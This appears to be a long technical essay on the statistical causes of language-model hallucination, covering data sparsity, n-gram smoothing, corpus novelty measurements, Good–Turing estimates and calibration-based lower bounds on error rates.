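In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) study models that generate statements instead of answering questions. All the training statements are true, and the hallucination rate is the probability that a generated statement is outside the set of facts.

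The impossibility result concerns a learning method that has to choose between two candidate models. If all statements are points on a line, one candidate generates points evenly from the left half and the other from the right half. The facts include every point in one half but only scattered points in the other, and the training data come equally from both halves. If there are enough scattered points, the sample will probably contain no repeats, so the scattered half will look exactly like the full one.

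The data then provide no basis for choosing between the candidates. One never hallucinates, while the other has a hallucination rate of 100%. For any method of choosing, there is an arrangement of facts under which the method picks the wrong candidate more than a third of the time. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because for any sample size there is an arrangement with enough scattered points to cause the same problem.

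This result depends on limiting the choice to two candidates, neither of which matches the data. Without that limit, a model could repeat training statements at random and never generate a false one. Such a model would produce nothing new, so Wu and colleagues also require the model to be at least as informative as the source of the data. One of their measures of informativeness is the probability that the model generates a statement outside the training sample.

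A model can meet this requirement with a low hallucination rate if the set of facts belongs to a limited enough class of possible sets. The relevant measure is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false. For C unrelated yes-or-no facts, the VC dimension is C. If instead the statements are numbered, and all those up to some unknown cut-off are true and the rest are false, the VC dimension is 1 however many statements there are, because a later statement can't be true if an earlier one is false.

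The method considers every set in the class that contains all the training statements. It then picks the most informative distribution that would have a low hallucination rate under every one of these sets. With enough data, the source itself probably passes this test, so the chosen distribution is at least as informative as the source. For VC dimension d, the number of examples required for a hallucination rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is no more than a constant times

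(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The bound does not include the number of possible statements. Where the toy case had C, it has d, the number of facts that can vary independently. Wu and colleagues also show that some classes require at least a number of examples proportional to d/ε.

Applying the formula to language would require a value for d. Wu and colleagues point out that d is finite if a neural network can specify the set of facts, but a finite d can still be large. If the facts include birthdays, d is at least the number of people.

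Enough data may still not suffice in practice, because the method takes too much computation. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study a learner that sees random members of an unknown set, such as the valid programs in a programming language, and must generate members almost evenly. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed scales with the VC dimension. But under a cryptographic assumption, they construct a class of sets that no efficient algorithm can learn to generate from, even though finding a rule that fits labelled examples and generating from a known rule are both easy. Some failures could therefore come from too little computation, even when the corpus is large enough.

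### Counting facts

A theorem in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* covers the toy case of yes-or-no facts. It states that learning m independent facts to within an error of ε, with confidence 1 − δ, requires on the order of (m/ε²) · log(m/δ) examples. That many examples would be enough, but the proof presents this number as the minimum.

The toy case is a counterexample. After N random examples, the probability that any of the m facts is missing is at most m · e^(−N/m). So m · ln(m/δ) examples are enough to include every fact with confidence 1 − δ, and a memoriser then makes no errors. For a million facts and 95% confidence, that is about 17 million examples. With an ε of 1%, the paper's formula gives 10,000 times as many, and the gap grows without limit as ε shrinks. The number of examples must still grow at least in proportion to the number of unrelated facts.

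The same paper defines a coverage ratio, the number of facts in the training data divided by the number of facts about the world. For any finite corpus, this ratio approaches zero as the number of facts about the world grows. The arithmetic is correct, but unless people ask about every fact equally often, the ratio does not equal the share of questions that the corpus covers.

Suppose 99% of all questions are about a million well-known facts, and the rest are about a trillion obscure ones. A corpus with only the well-known facts has a coverage ratio of about one in a million, but a model that memorizes them answers 99% of questions correctly. Conversely, a corpus could contain 99% of all facts and be of little use to people who mostly ask about last week's news.

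The coverage ratio also doesn't account for inference. There are infinitely many correct sums, so the ratio is zero for any finite corpus, but a model that can add can work out the sums it hasn't seen. The paper asserts that errors are much more likely on facts missing from the training data, which is plausible for birthdays but doesn't follow from the ratio.

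## How models handle contexts they have never seen

A corpus can miss nearly all possible contexts and still contain most of the short phrases people write. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have measured how much real text a corpus misses.

### How much of ordinary text is new

Brown, deSouza and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, counted the word sequences in 365,893,263 words of English. Their vocabulary of 260,741 entries allows 1.77 × 10¹⁶ three-word sequences, of which about 75 million, or four in every billion, occurred in the text. They used the number of sequences that occurred only once to estimate that 14.7% of the three-word sequences and 2.2% of the two-word sequences in a fresh sample of English would be new. About 85% of the three-word sequences in new text would therefore already be in the corpus, even though it contained almost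 none of the possible ones. Each unseen sequence is rare, but there are so many that together they make up a substantial part of new text.

A smaller training corpus lacks more of the word sequences that appear in new text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared held-out text with Wikitext-103, a training set of less than one gigabyte, and found that 6% of the word pairs and 31% of the three-word sequences in the held-out text did not appear in the training set.

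Modern corpora are thousands of times larger, but they still lack many short sequences. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, a public training corpus. They looked up every sequence of up to five tokens in the questions of three standard tests. TriviaQA and NQ-Open test general knowledge, while CoQA asks about a passage the model can read.

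| Sequence length | Absent, TriviaQA | Absent, NQ-Open | Absent, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 3 tokens | 3.33% | 4.79% | 1.56% |
| 4 tokens | 14.97% | 21.09% | 9.40% |
| 5 tokens | 31.99% | 44.44% | 24.80% |

Many of the missing sequences are unremarkable, such as "asked king to send him" and "what is classified using the". Some others are missing because of capitalization. The missing NQ-Open sequences listed in the paper are all in lower case, and an exact search for "does the paraguay" will not find "does the Paraguay". The phrase "completion of tower of london" is also absent, but the corpus may still contain the date the Tower of London was finished.

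*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) checked longer sequences against the Pile, a corpus of 334 billion tokens. The sequences came from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. The Pile lacked 5% of the two-token sequences, 98% of the ten-token sequences and all of the 100-token sequences.

The 5% figure for pairs is about a hundred times what Zhang and colleagues found. The larger corpus explains some of the difference, and the rest may arise because scientific papers contain more symbols and unusual names than quiz questions do. Duplicates also affect the share of new sequences. Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the Pile's own held-out documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training part, so they used later text instead. The share therefore depends a good deal on which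 texts are compared.

Another measure of novelty is how far back from each token an exact match extends. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Infini-gram*, using a version of the Pile from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. For the median token, the longest match covered only the six tokens before it. Vakilian and colleagues found that models sometimes need more than 96 tokens of context to predict the next token confidently. A context that long almost never has an exact match.

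The share that is new varies more for whole questions than for short phrases. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of internet text and searched it for entries from 24 tests. They called an entry contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared word for word. In one filtered training corpus of 17 terabytes, 40.1% of the reading passages in SQuAD and 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, were contaminated. For GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two harder and more recent tests, the figure was zero. By this measure, the share of new entries in these four tests ranged from about 60% to 100%.

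### Why long contexts are almost always new

Nearly all long sequences are new, even if one leaves out gibberish. A rough calculation shows why, using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), defines it for a text of N tokens as

perplexity = P(w₁w₂…w_N)^(−1/N)

where P is the probability the model gives to the text. Perplexity is roughly the number of live options at each step. If a model gives red, blue and green equal probabilities, its perplexity is 3 on any sequence of those colours. If it gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is 1.89, although there are still three colours to choose from.

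Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary text has a perplexity of 10. A given opening then has about 10ⁿ plausible continuations of n tokens. This is far fewer than the 10⁵ⁿ that a vocabulary of 100,000 allows, but it still exceeds the size of any corpus when n is large enough.

| Length of continuation | Plausible continuations | Largest share that 10¹³ tokens could include |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10¹⁰ | all |
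| 15 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 1% |
| 20 tokens | 10²⁰ | one in 10 million |
| 50 tokens | 10⁵⁰ | one in 10³⁷ |

A corpus a hundred times larger would extend coverage by only two tokens. Real text becomes new even sooner than the table suggests, since 98% of ten-token sequences did not appear in the Pile. The table counts the continuations of a single opening, but a corpus has to cover an enormous number of openings, and repeated passages take up many of its tokens.

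Merrill and colleagues derive a related lower bound. If no token ever has a probability above q, a new sequence of n tokens matches any particular sequence in the corpus with a probability of at most qⁿ. The probability that it matches none of them is then at least

1 − |C|·qⁿ

where |C| is the corpus size in tokens. With q = 0.1 and 10¹³ tokens, at least 99% of 15-token sequences must be new. A perplexity of 10 doesn't guarantee this, because perplexity is an average and the bound needs a limit on every token. In real text, some tokens are almost certain.

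To allow for this, Merrill and colleagues let a tenth of the tokens be fully predictable and limit each of the rest to a probability of about 0.29. For a corpus the size of the Pile, the bound then sets no minimum on the share of new sequences at lengths up to 23 tokens, but at least 99.9% of 30-token sequences must be new. They acknowledge that the assumption may be too strong, and it clearly fails for stock text. Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, reproduced a 64-token piece of a software licence that occurs there about 45,000 times.

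Apart from boilerplate, nearly every context longer than a sentence or two is new to the model. If a new context were enough to cause an error, language models would be wrong almost all the time.

### Giving unseen sequences a probability

Language models had to deal with unseen sequences long before neural networks became common. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a training corpus. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) shows how such a model fails, using a three-sentence corpus: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book", and "She read a book by Cher".

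Suppose the model looks only at the previous word. To get the probability of "read" after "John", it divides the number of times "John read" occurs by the number of times "John" occurs, which gives 1. The sentence "John read a book" gets a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 0.06, where the last factor is the probability that the sentence ends after "book". But "Cher read a book" gets zero, because "Cher read" never occurs. In speech recognition, the main use of these models at the time, a zero meant that the program could never transcribe the sentence, however clearly someone said it.

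Smoothing solves this by taking some probability from sequences that occurred and giving it to ones that didn't. The simplest method, add-one smoothing, pretends that every pair occurred once more than it did. In the toy corpus, 12 things can follow "Cher": any of the 11 words, or the end of the sentence. "Cher" occurs once, at the end of a sentence, so the end gets a probability of 2/13 and each word gets 1/13. The probability of "Cher read a book" rises from zero to about 0.00002. (Chen and Goodman get 0.00003 because they don't count the end of the sentence as a vocabulary item.)

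Add-one smoothing is crude because it makes "Cher Moby" as likely as "Cher read" and reduces the probability of the only continuation of "Cher" in the data, the end of the sentence, from 1 to 0.15. Back-off does better by using a shorter context when the longer one doesn't help. It first subtracts a discount, here 0.5, from each observed count, so the end of the sentence has a probability of 0.5 after "Cher". It then divides the other 0.5 among the 11 words in proportion to how often each occurs in the corpus. "Read" accounts for 3 of their 15 occurrences, so it gets 0.5 × 3/15 = 0.10.

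Kneser–Ney smoothing can use the same discount but shares out the freed probability according to how many different words each word follows. "A" and "book" both occur twice, but "a" follows only "read", while "book" follows both "a" and "different", so "book" is a better guess after a word like "Cher". The usual illustration is "Francisco", which may be common in a corpus but almost always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after any other word.

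| What follows "Cher" | No smoothing | Add-one | Back-off | Kneser–Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of sentence | 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| read | 0 | 0.077 | 0.10 | 0.107 |
| book | 0 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| a | 0 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.036 |
| Moby | 0 | 0.077 | 0.033 | 0.036 |

Methods like Kneser–Ney make sparse counts usable, and Chen and Goodman found that a variation on it consistently did better than every other method they tried. Brown and colleagues combined the counts of single words, pairs and triples into one model and tested it on a million words of varied English. Its perplexity was 244, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 244 equally likely words, out of a vocabulary of 260,741.

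Liu and colleagues applied a form of back-off to the Pile. For each token, their program found the longest stretch of text immediately before it that had an exact match in the corpus, and predicted whatever had followed the match. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a model limited to four tokens of context. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was above 75%. The program was good at finishing common phrases and partly written names, but much worse at producing the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact.

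The probabilities these methods assign measure how well a sentence fits the patterns in the corpus, not whether it is true. In the toy corpus, even without smoothing, "John read Moby Dick" has a probability of 1/3 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/9, and so does "Mary read Moby Dick", although the corpus supports only the first. After "read", the model has no information about who is reading, so it treats all three readers alike. Smoothing makes further sentences possible, such as "Moby read Cher", but with lower probabilities.

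### Learning which words are alike

Back-off deals with a new context by ignoring part of it. A model can instead keep every word and use what it has learned about similar words. Brown and colleagues observed that the words found near "Thursday" are much like those found near "Friday", so what a model learns about one should help it with the other.

They sorted their vocabulary into 1,000 classes with a program that repeatedly merged the two classes whose merger lost the least information about neighbouring words. Nobody told the program what the words meant, but one of the resulting classes consisted of days of the week and another of months. A model can then predict in two stages:

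P(word | earlier words) = P(word | its class) × P(its class | classes of the earlier words)

For three-word sequences, this reduces the number of quantities to estimate from 1.77 × 10¹⁶ to about a billion. If the corpus contains "closed on Friday" but not "closed on Thursday", the model can still give the second phrase a reasonable probability.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that statistics could not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences if neither had ever occurred. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, and the same words in reverse, which are not. Presumably neither had occurred before, so he reasoned that a statistical model would have to reject both equally. That is true of a model that counts exact sequences without smoothing, but not of one that groups words into classes. Both versions contain the same words, so the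 factors for choosing each word from its class are identical and cancel when the two probabilities are compared. The versions then differ only in the order of their classes, and adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb is an ordinary pattern in English, unlike its reverse. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested this in 2000 with a related model that learned its classes from newspaper text, and it made the grammatical version about 200,000 times more probable.

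The example also shows the limits of this kind of knowledge. The grammatical version is more probable, but ideas still don't sleep.

Putting each word in a single class is restrictive, because words resemble each other in different ways. Bengio and colleagues instead had a neural network learn a list of numbers for each word, called a distributed representation. "Friday" can then be close to "Thursday" in some respects and to "weekend" in others. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to tell a billion words apart, far more than the 30 groups that 30 classes allow.

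This was their answer to the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of combinations as variables are added. The number of similar contexts that one example can inform also grows exponentially. If each word in a ten-word sentence has ten close substitutes, the sentence provides some evidence about 10¹⁰ others. In the terms of the blogger's derivation, learned similarity widens the kernel without discarding the rest of the context.

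Neural networks still predict a sequence better when that exact sequence occurred in their training data. Merrill and colleagues measured how well Pythia-12B predicted the last token of sequences that had occurred in the Pile, its training data, and of sequences where only the part before the last token had occurred. For sequences of more than ten tokens, the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) was about half as large when the whole sequence had occurred. Halving the loss would raise a probability of 1% to 10%, for example. Some of the difference in loss may arise because text that people repeat is easier to predict anyway.

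### Evidence from new text and from rules

If novelty caused errors, more novel text should be lower in quality. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both novelty and quality. The researchers gave several open models 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a physical problem with whatever objects were available. They measured novelty as the share of short token sequences in each answer that did not occur in the model's training data. GPT-4o graded the quality of the answers, and the researchers rescaled its grades to run from 0 to 1.

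The table gives some of their results for five-token sequences. OLMo is a family of models whose training data are public, and the "Instruct" version received further training on how to respond.

| Task and writer | New five-token sequences | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry, OLMo-7B | 41% | 0.39 |
| Poetry, OLMo-7B-Instruct | 71% | 0.62 |
| Poetry, people | 36% | 0.63 |
| Physical problems, OLMo-1B | 51% | 0.28 |
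| Physical problems, people | 60% | 0.91 |

Further training made the poetry both more novel and better. In the physical problems, people used more new sequences than the small model did and gave far better answers. But novelty can also come from incoherence. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature, the share of new sequences kept growing, but past some point the quality fell. The grades agreed only moderately with human judgments and mostly concerned style and usefulness. Only the physical problems come close to testing correctness, because their solutions had to be workable.

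Rules provide a clearer test, because an answer is either right or wrong. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong answers in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A rule for counting letters works for any word, including one that nobody has written before. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, reliably gets such questions right. It spells out the word, checks each letter and adds up the matches.

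Part of the difficulty for V3 is that a model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. Spelling the word out turns an unfamiliar question into a series of easy ones. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data can't explain why one succeeds and the other fails. This is only a small example, but it shows that a model can fail on a question for reasons other than missing facts.

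### A sum and a birthday

A model might be asked two questions it has never seen, one about the sum of 4,738,291,605 and 2,916,540,877 and the other about the birthday of a private person who appears nowhere in the corpus.

A model that could only answer sums it had seen in training would fail at almost all additions of two ten-digit numbers. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, and therefore about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of them. Even if a corpus of 10¹³ tokens consisted only of such sums, and each sum took up a single token, it would contain at most one in eight million of the possible pairs.

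But column addition breaks each of these sums into small steps. Each step takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A model that has learned these 200 cases and applies them from right to left can answer all 8 × 10¹⁹ questions. For the sum above, it would get 7,654,832,482. Almost any text that contains arithmetic provides evidence about the 200 cases, so the model has a lot of evidence for answering this question even though the question is new.

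The wording of the birthday question, by contrast, is completely familiar. A corpus contains many sentences about when people were born, and a model can learn from them that the answer is a date, how to write it, and perhaps that some dates are slightly more common than others. But it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so even after seeing a billion of them, it would guess wrong about 99.7% of the time.

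When a model has never seen a person's birthday, other people's birthdays teach it what a convincing answer looks like but not which date is right. A model that generalises well from them gives a properly written date, even if the date is wrong. If it had learned nothing from them, it might respond with gibberish, which would be an error but not a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

Many questions fall between these extremes. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The answers were a 2002 thesis on boosting and online algorithms, a 2005 thesis on algebraic methods in machine learning, and a 2007 thesis on learning and playing games. All three titles and years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001), but the titles were plausible for a researcher in machine learning theory. Related text was enough to narrow down the subject and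 the decade, but not to determine the title.

### When shared evidence misleads

The main objection to the sparsity argument is that models can generalise, but generalising does not produce a correct answer in every new context. A defender of the argument can reply that whatever lets a model carry correct answers from one context to another also lets it carry over wrong ones.

Column addition shows how one learned mistake can cause many wrong answers. Suppose a model has learned 199 of the 200 cases correctly but gives 6 as the last digit of 7 + 8 when there is no carry. It will get about one in 20 ten-digit sums wrong, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ of them. If a model had instead memorised each sum separately, one mistake would affect only one sum.

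Similarity between words can mislead a model in the same way. Brown and colleagues point out that people rarely say "Thank God it's Thursday" or worry about Thursday the 13th. A model that represents each of these words only as a day of the week will assign "the 13th" the same probability after every day, so it wrongly applies evidence from Friday to Thursday.

A model can also treat two contexts as the same when they need different answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should continue with "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it must give the same probabilities for the next word in both. If each sentence is equally common and these are the only two endings, the model is wrong at least half the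 time. More data would not lower this error rate, even if both sentences appeared a million times in the corpus.

Generalisation also becomes less reliable as questions move away from the training data. *N-gram Language Models* compares models trained on Shakespeare with models trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. Both sources are in English, but the sentences the models generate share almost no phrases, even short ones, and a model trained on one source would be nearly useless for predicting the other. Neural networks share evidence across contexts much more widely than n-gram models do, but they face the same difficulty because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. For example, a corpus that only has sums of short numbers fits both ordinary addition and a rule that works for short numbers but fails for long ones.

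These replies show that generalisation can fail when the model has learned a wrong rule, ignored a relevant word or been asked an unfamiliar kind of question. The number of contexts did not cause any of these failures. The error rate depends on how often such failures occur in use.

Errors also occur in contexts that the corpus contains word for word. A corpus may repeat a popular misconception many times, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models have reproduced errors from their training data. A corpus may also contain a question without its answer, in which case an exact match helps the model no more than a new context would. *Infini-gram mini* reports that about 30% of the contaminated test questions it examined in a web crawl from early 2025 appeared without the correct answer.

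A new context is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an error. The second step of the sparsity argument is that a context missing from the corpus has little support. This is true only if nothing else in the corpus bears on the answer, which is the case for a new question about a birthday but not for a new sum.

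## Facts that cannot be inferred: the floor set by facts seen once

The sparsity argument does hold for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, though the number of possible contexts is irrelevant to them. The relevant quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next statement drawn from a source does not appear in the training sample. One can estimate it from the facts that occur exactly once in that sample.

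### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone picks ten birthday notices at random from a large archive, and they name these people:

Ana, Ben, Ana, Cho, Ben, Ana, Dev, Ana, Ben, Eli

Cho, Dev and Eli each appear once, so three of the ten notices are singletons and the singleton rate is 30%. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass equals this rate, so the next notice has an estimated 30% chance of naming somebody new. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Alan Turing.

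To see why it works, set the last notice aside. The chance that it names somebody who is not in the other nine is, by definition, the missing mass after nine draws. If it does, that person appears exactly once in the full ten. The order of the draws doesn't matter, so every notice has the same chance of being a singleton. In general, if p(y) is the probability of drawing item y, then

expected singleton rate in n draws = Σ p(y)·(1 − p(y))ⁿ⁻¹ = expected missing mass after n − 1 draws

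One more draw lowers the expected missing mass by at most 1/n, so the estimate also serves for the full sample.

The method doesn't require knowing how many items exist or how common each one is. Brown and colleagues used it to estimate how many word sequences in fresh English text would be new. It also agrees with the exact calculation for equally likely questions. With as many random examples as questions, the expected singleton rate is 37%, the same as the share of questions missing from the training set.

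Small samples give unreliable estimates. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee that, with 99% confidence, the estimate from n draws is within 1/n + 2.42·√(ln 400 / n) of the true missing mass. For ten draws this margin is greater than 1, so the guarantee rules out no possible value. For 100 million draws the margin is about 0.0006.

### The floor for a calibrated model

Kalai and Vempala apply the estimate to what they call factoids. A factoid is a plausible piece of information, true or false, that no one could work out from a rule. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. In their setting, each training document contains at most one factoid, all the factoids in the training data are true, and the documents are independent draws from one unchanging source. The model then writes documents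 without a prompt.

The first assumption is that facts are sparse, meaning that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones. The second is that facts are regular, meaning that, given the training data, every unseen factoid has the same chance of being true and the same expected probability of being the next one drawn from the source.

The theorem also depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in the source. Kalai and Vempala group the factoids to which the model gives the same probability, and call the model calibrated if, for every group, that probability equals the group's average probability in the source. The table shows an invented source with six factoids, two of which, A and B, appear in the training data.

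| Factoid | Source | Calibrated model | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true, seen) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B (true, seen) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C (true, unseen) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D, E and F (false, unseen) | 0 | 0.05 each | 0 |

The calibrated model spreads the missing mass of 0.2 evenly over the four unseen factoids. Three of them are false, so its hallucination rate is 15%. With 999 false ones instead of three, the rate would be 19.98%.

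A perfect copy of the source would be calibrated and would never hallucinate, but the training data don't show that C is the true unseen factoid. A model that put all 0.2 on one unseen factoid would be wrong three times out of four. The memoriser never writes anything unseen, so it doesn't hallucinate, but it is miscalibrated. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the source's, after the source's probabilities are replaced with their group averages. For the memoriser it is 0.2, which equals the missing mass.

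Kalai and Vempala prove that this trade-off is general. For a source with at least eˢ false factoids for every true one, and for any learning method,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6·ln(6/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of training documents.

The proof follows the example. By the Good–Turing estimate, the source gives unseen facts a total probability close to the singleton rate. A calibrated model must give unseen factoids nearly as much. Averaging within a group that mixes seen and unseen factoids could shift some probability towards the seen ones, but the shift is small because the seen factoids are few compared with the unseen ones and, by regularity, no unseen one is expected to carry much probability. Nothing in the training data separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, so almost all the probability the model gives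 to unseen factoids goes to false ones. These steps bound the average shortfall. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with high probability, which is why the third term is divided by δ.

Suppose each lunch could involve any of 1,000 foods at any of 10,000 places, and half of 100 million posts describe a meal that no other post mentions. At 99% confidence, the last two terms are about 0.00003 and 0.0006, so the floor is 0.499 minus miscalibration. These lunches aren't perfectly regular, because learning what somebody ate rules out every alternative for that meal. A relaxed version of the theorem covers this case. It allows an unseen factoid to be up to r times as likely as the average one and multiplies the third term by r, which has a negligible effect for posts like these.

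The theorem is far less useful for birthdays. Each right date has only 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, at 99% confidence. That is higher than most singleton rates, and a rate of 0.2, for example, would give no floor.

No stronger floor is possible in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a method that memorises the training facts. It writes a random unseen factoid with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise repeats a random fact it has seen. The method is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. It would be useless as a language model, but it shows that data of this kind don't force a calibrated model to hallucinate more.

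### Facts outside the theorem

Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about such facts.

They also discuss facts that appear repeatedly in texts. A published article is likely to appear in several indexes and on its authors' CVs and web pages, so few references should be singletons in a large corpus. The floor for references is then low, and the invented references that Smith and colleagues collected need another explanation, for which Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives country capitals as another example, since texts mention every capital many times and language models rarely get them wrong.

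The theorem also applies separately to different kinds of facts, each with its own singleton rate and miscalibration. A model could therefore have a floor near one half for lunches and near zero for capitals, a difference that an average over the whole corpus would hide.

### From writing answers to judging them

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result by comparing two tasks, writing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the texts in the judging test are valid ones from the source, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a text if its own probability of writing that text is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. If V is the number of valid texts, then

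error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − miscalibration

Miscalibration here means, more narrowly, the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and the total probability the source assigns to those same texts.

The proof covers two ways the judge can fail. First, it can accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. Second, the judge can reject valid texts. Suppose these make up 30% of the source, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model must also write rejected texts 30% of the time. At most V of the rejected texts are valid, and the model writes each with probability at most 1/E, so valid texts account for at most V/E of the model's output and the rest of the 30% is errors.

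The bound is nearly exact for the birthday of one person who never appears in the training data. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the test, so the judge's error rate is one half. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7253%. The actual error is 364/365, or 99.7260%.

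The reduction also applies when data is ample. A judge can fail because the model is too simple for the task or because the judgement takes too much computation, as when a question asks for a coded message to be decrypted. These failures raise the writing error just as sparse data does.

### Questions, answers and "I don't know"

A second version of the result covers prompts, with separate lists of valid and wrong answers for each question. "I don't know" always counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues apply this version to their Arbitrary Facts model, in which each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of all other questions. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know", in proportions that can differ between questions. A question is a singleton if the training text gives its correct answer exactly once.

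For any learning method with N training examples, the theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The central step in the proof concerns questions whose answers are missing from the training data. Nothing the model learned depends on those answers, so we can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training. The judge's verdicts are fixed by then, so its expected error rate on each such question is one half, whatever the verdicts are. Doubling this gives a writing error of about one per unanswered question. By a version of the Good–Turing estimate, the probability of meeting such a question is close to the singleton rate.

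For birthdays W is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 10⁸ training examples, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, which leaves a floor of 0.18 minus miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most

singleton rate × (1 − 1/365) + 13/√N

The table compares the two limits for a singleton rate of 0.2.

| Training examples | Floor, before subtracting miscalibration | Rate that some calibrated model stays below |
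|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | none | 0.33 |
| 10⁶ | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 10⁸ | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.193 | 0.200 |

With many examples, the two limits are nearly equal, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error that any calibrated model can guarantee for facts of this kind. But this result requires questions with many possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so 2/W is 2 and the theorem gives no floor, even though a model that guessed would still get half of the unseen questions wrong.

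The singleton rate is easy to misread because its denominator is the number of training examples, not the number of distinct facts. In the sample of ten notices, it is three out of ten, although three of the five people appear only once. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is correct if "facts" means statements in the corpus. But if 20% of the people appear once and the others appear 20 times each, the singleton rate is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 20), or about 1.2%, and the floor is correspondingly low.

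The error rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training data. A service whose users mostly ask about obscure people would have a higher error rate than the theorem suggests.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus does not necessarily solve the problem. A calibrated model abstains as often as its training text does, but the people who wrote that text abstained when they lacked an answer, and the facts they didn't know need not be the ones missing from the corpus. In the Arbitrary Facts model, the near-optimal method abstains on an unseen question as often as the source does for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. Whether later training can teach a model to abstain on the right questions is a separate matter, because such training can make the model less calibrated.

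### Why pretraining favours calibration

All of these floors subtract miscalibration, so they constrain real models only if those models are reasonably well calibrated. Base models tend to be, because pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability the model gives to the text) over text from the source.

Take the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Let m be the total probability that the model gives to them, and a their total probability in the source. Now multiply the model's probability for each of these texts by a factor f, and rescale everything so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The loss changes by

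log(f·m + 1 − m) − a·log f

The slope of this expression at f = 1 is m − a. If m and a differ, a small change in f lowers the loss, so they must be equal at a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment. With the threshold at 1/E, the difference between m and a is exactly the miscalibration in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues.

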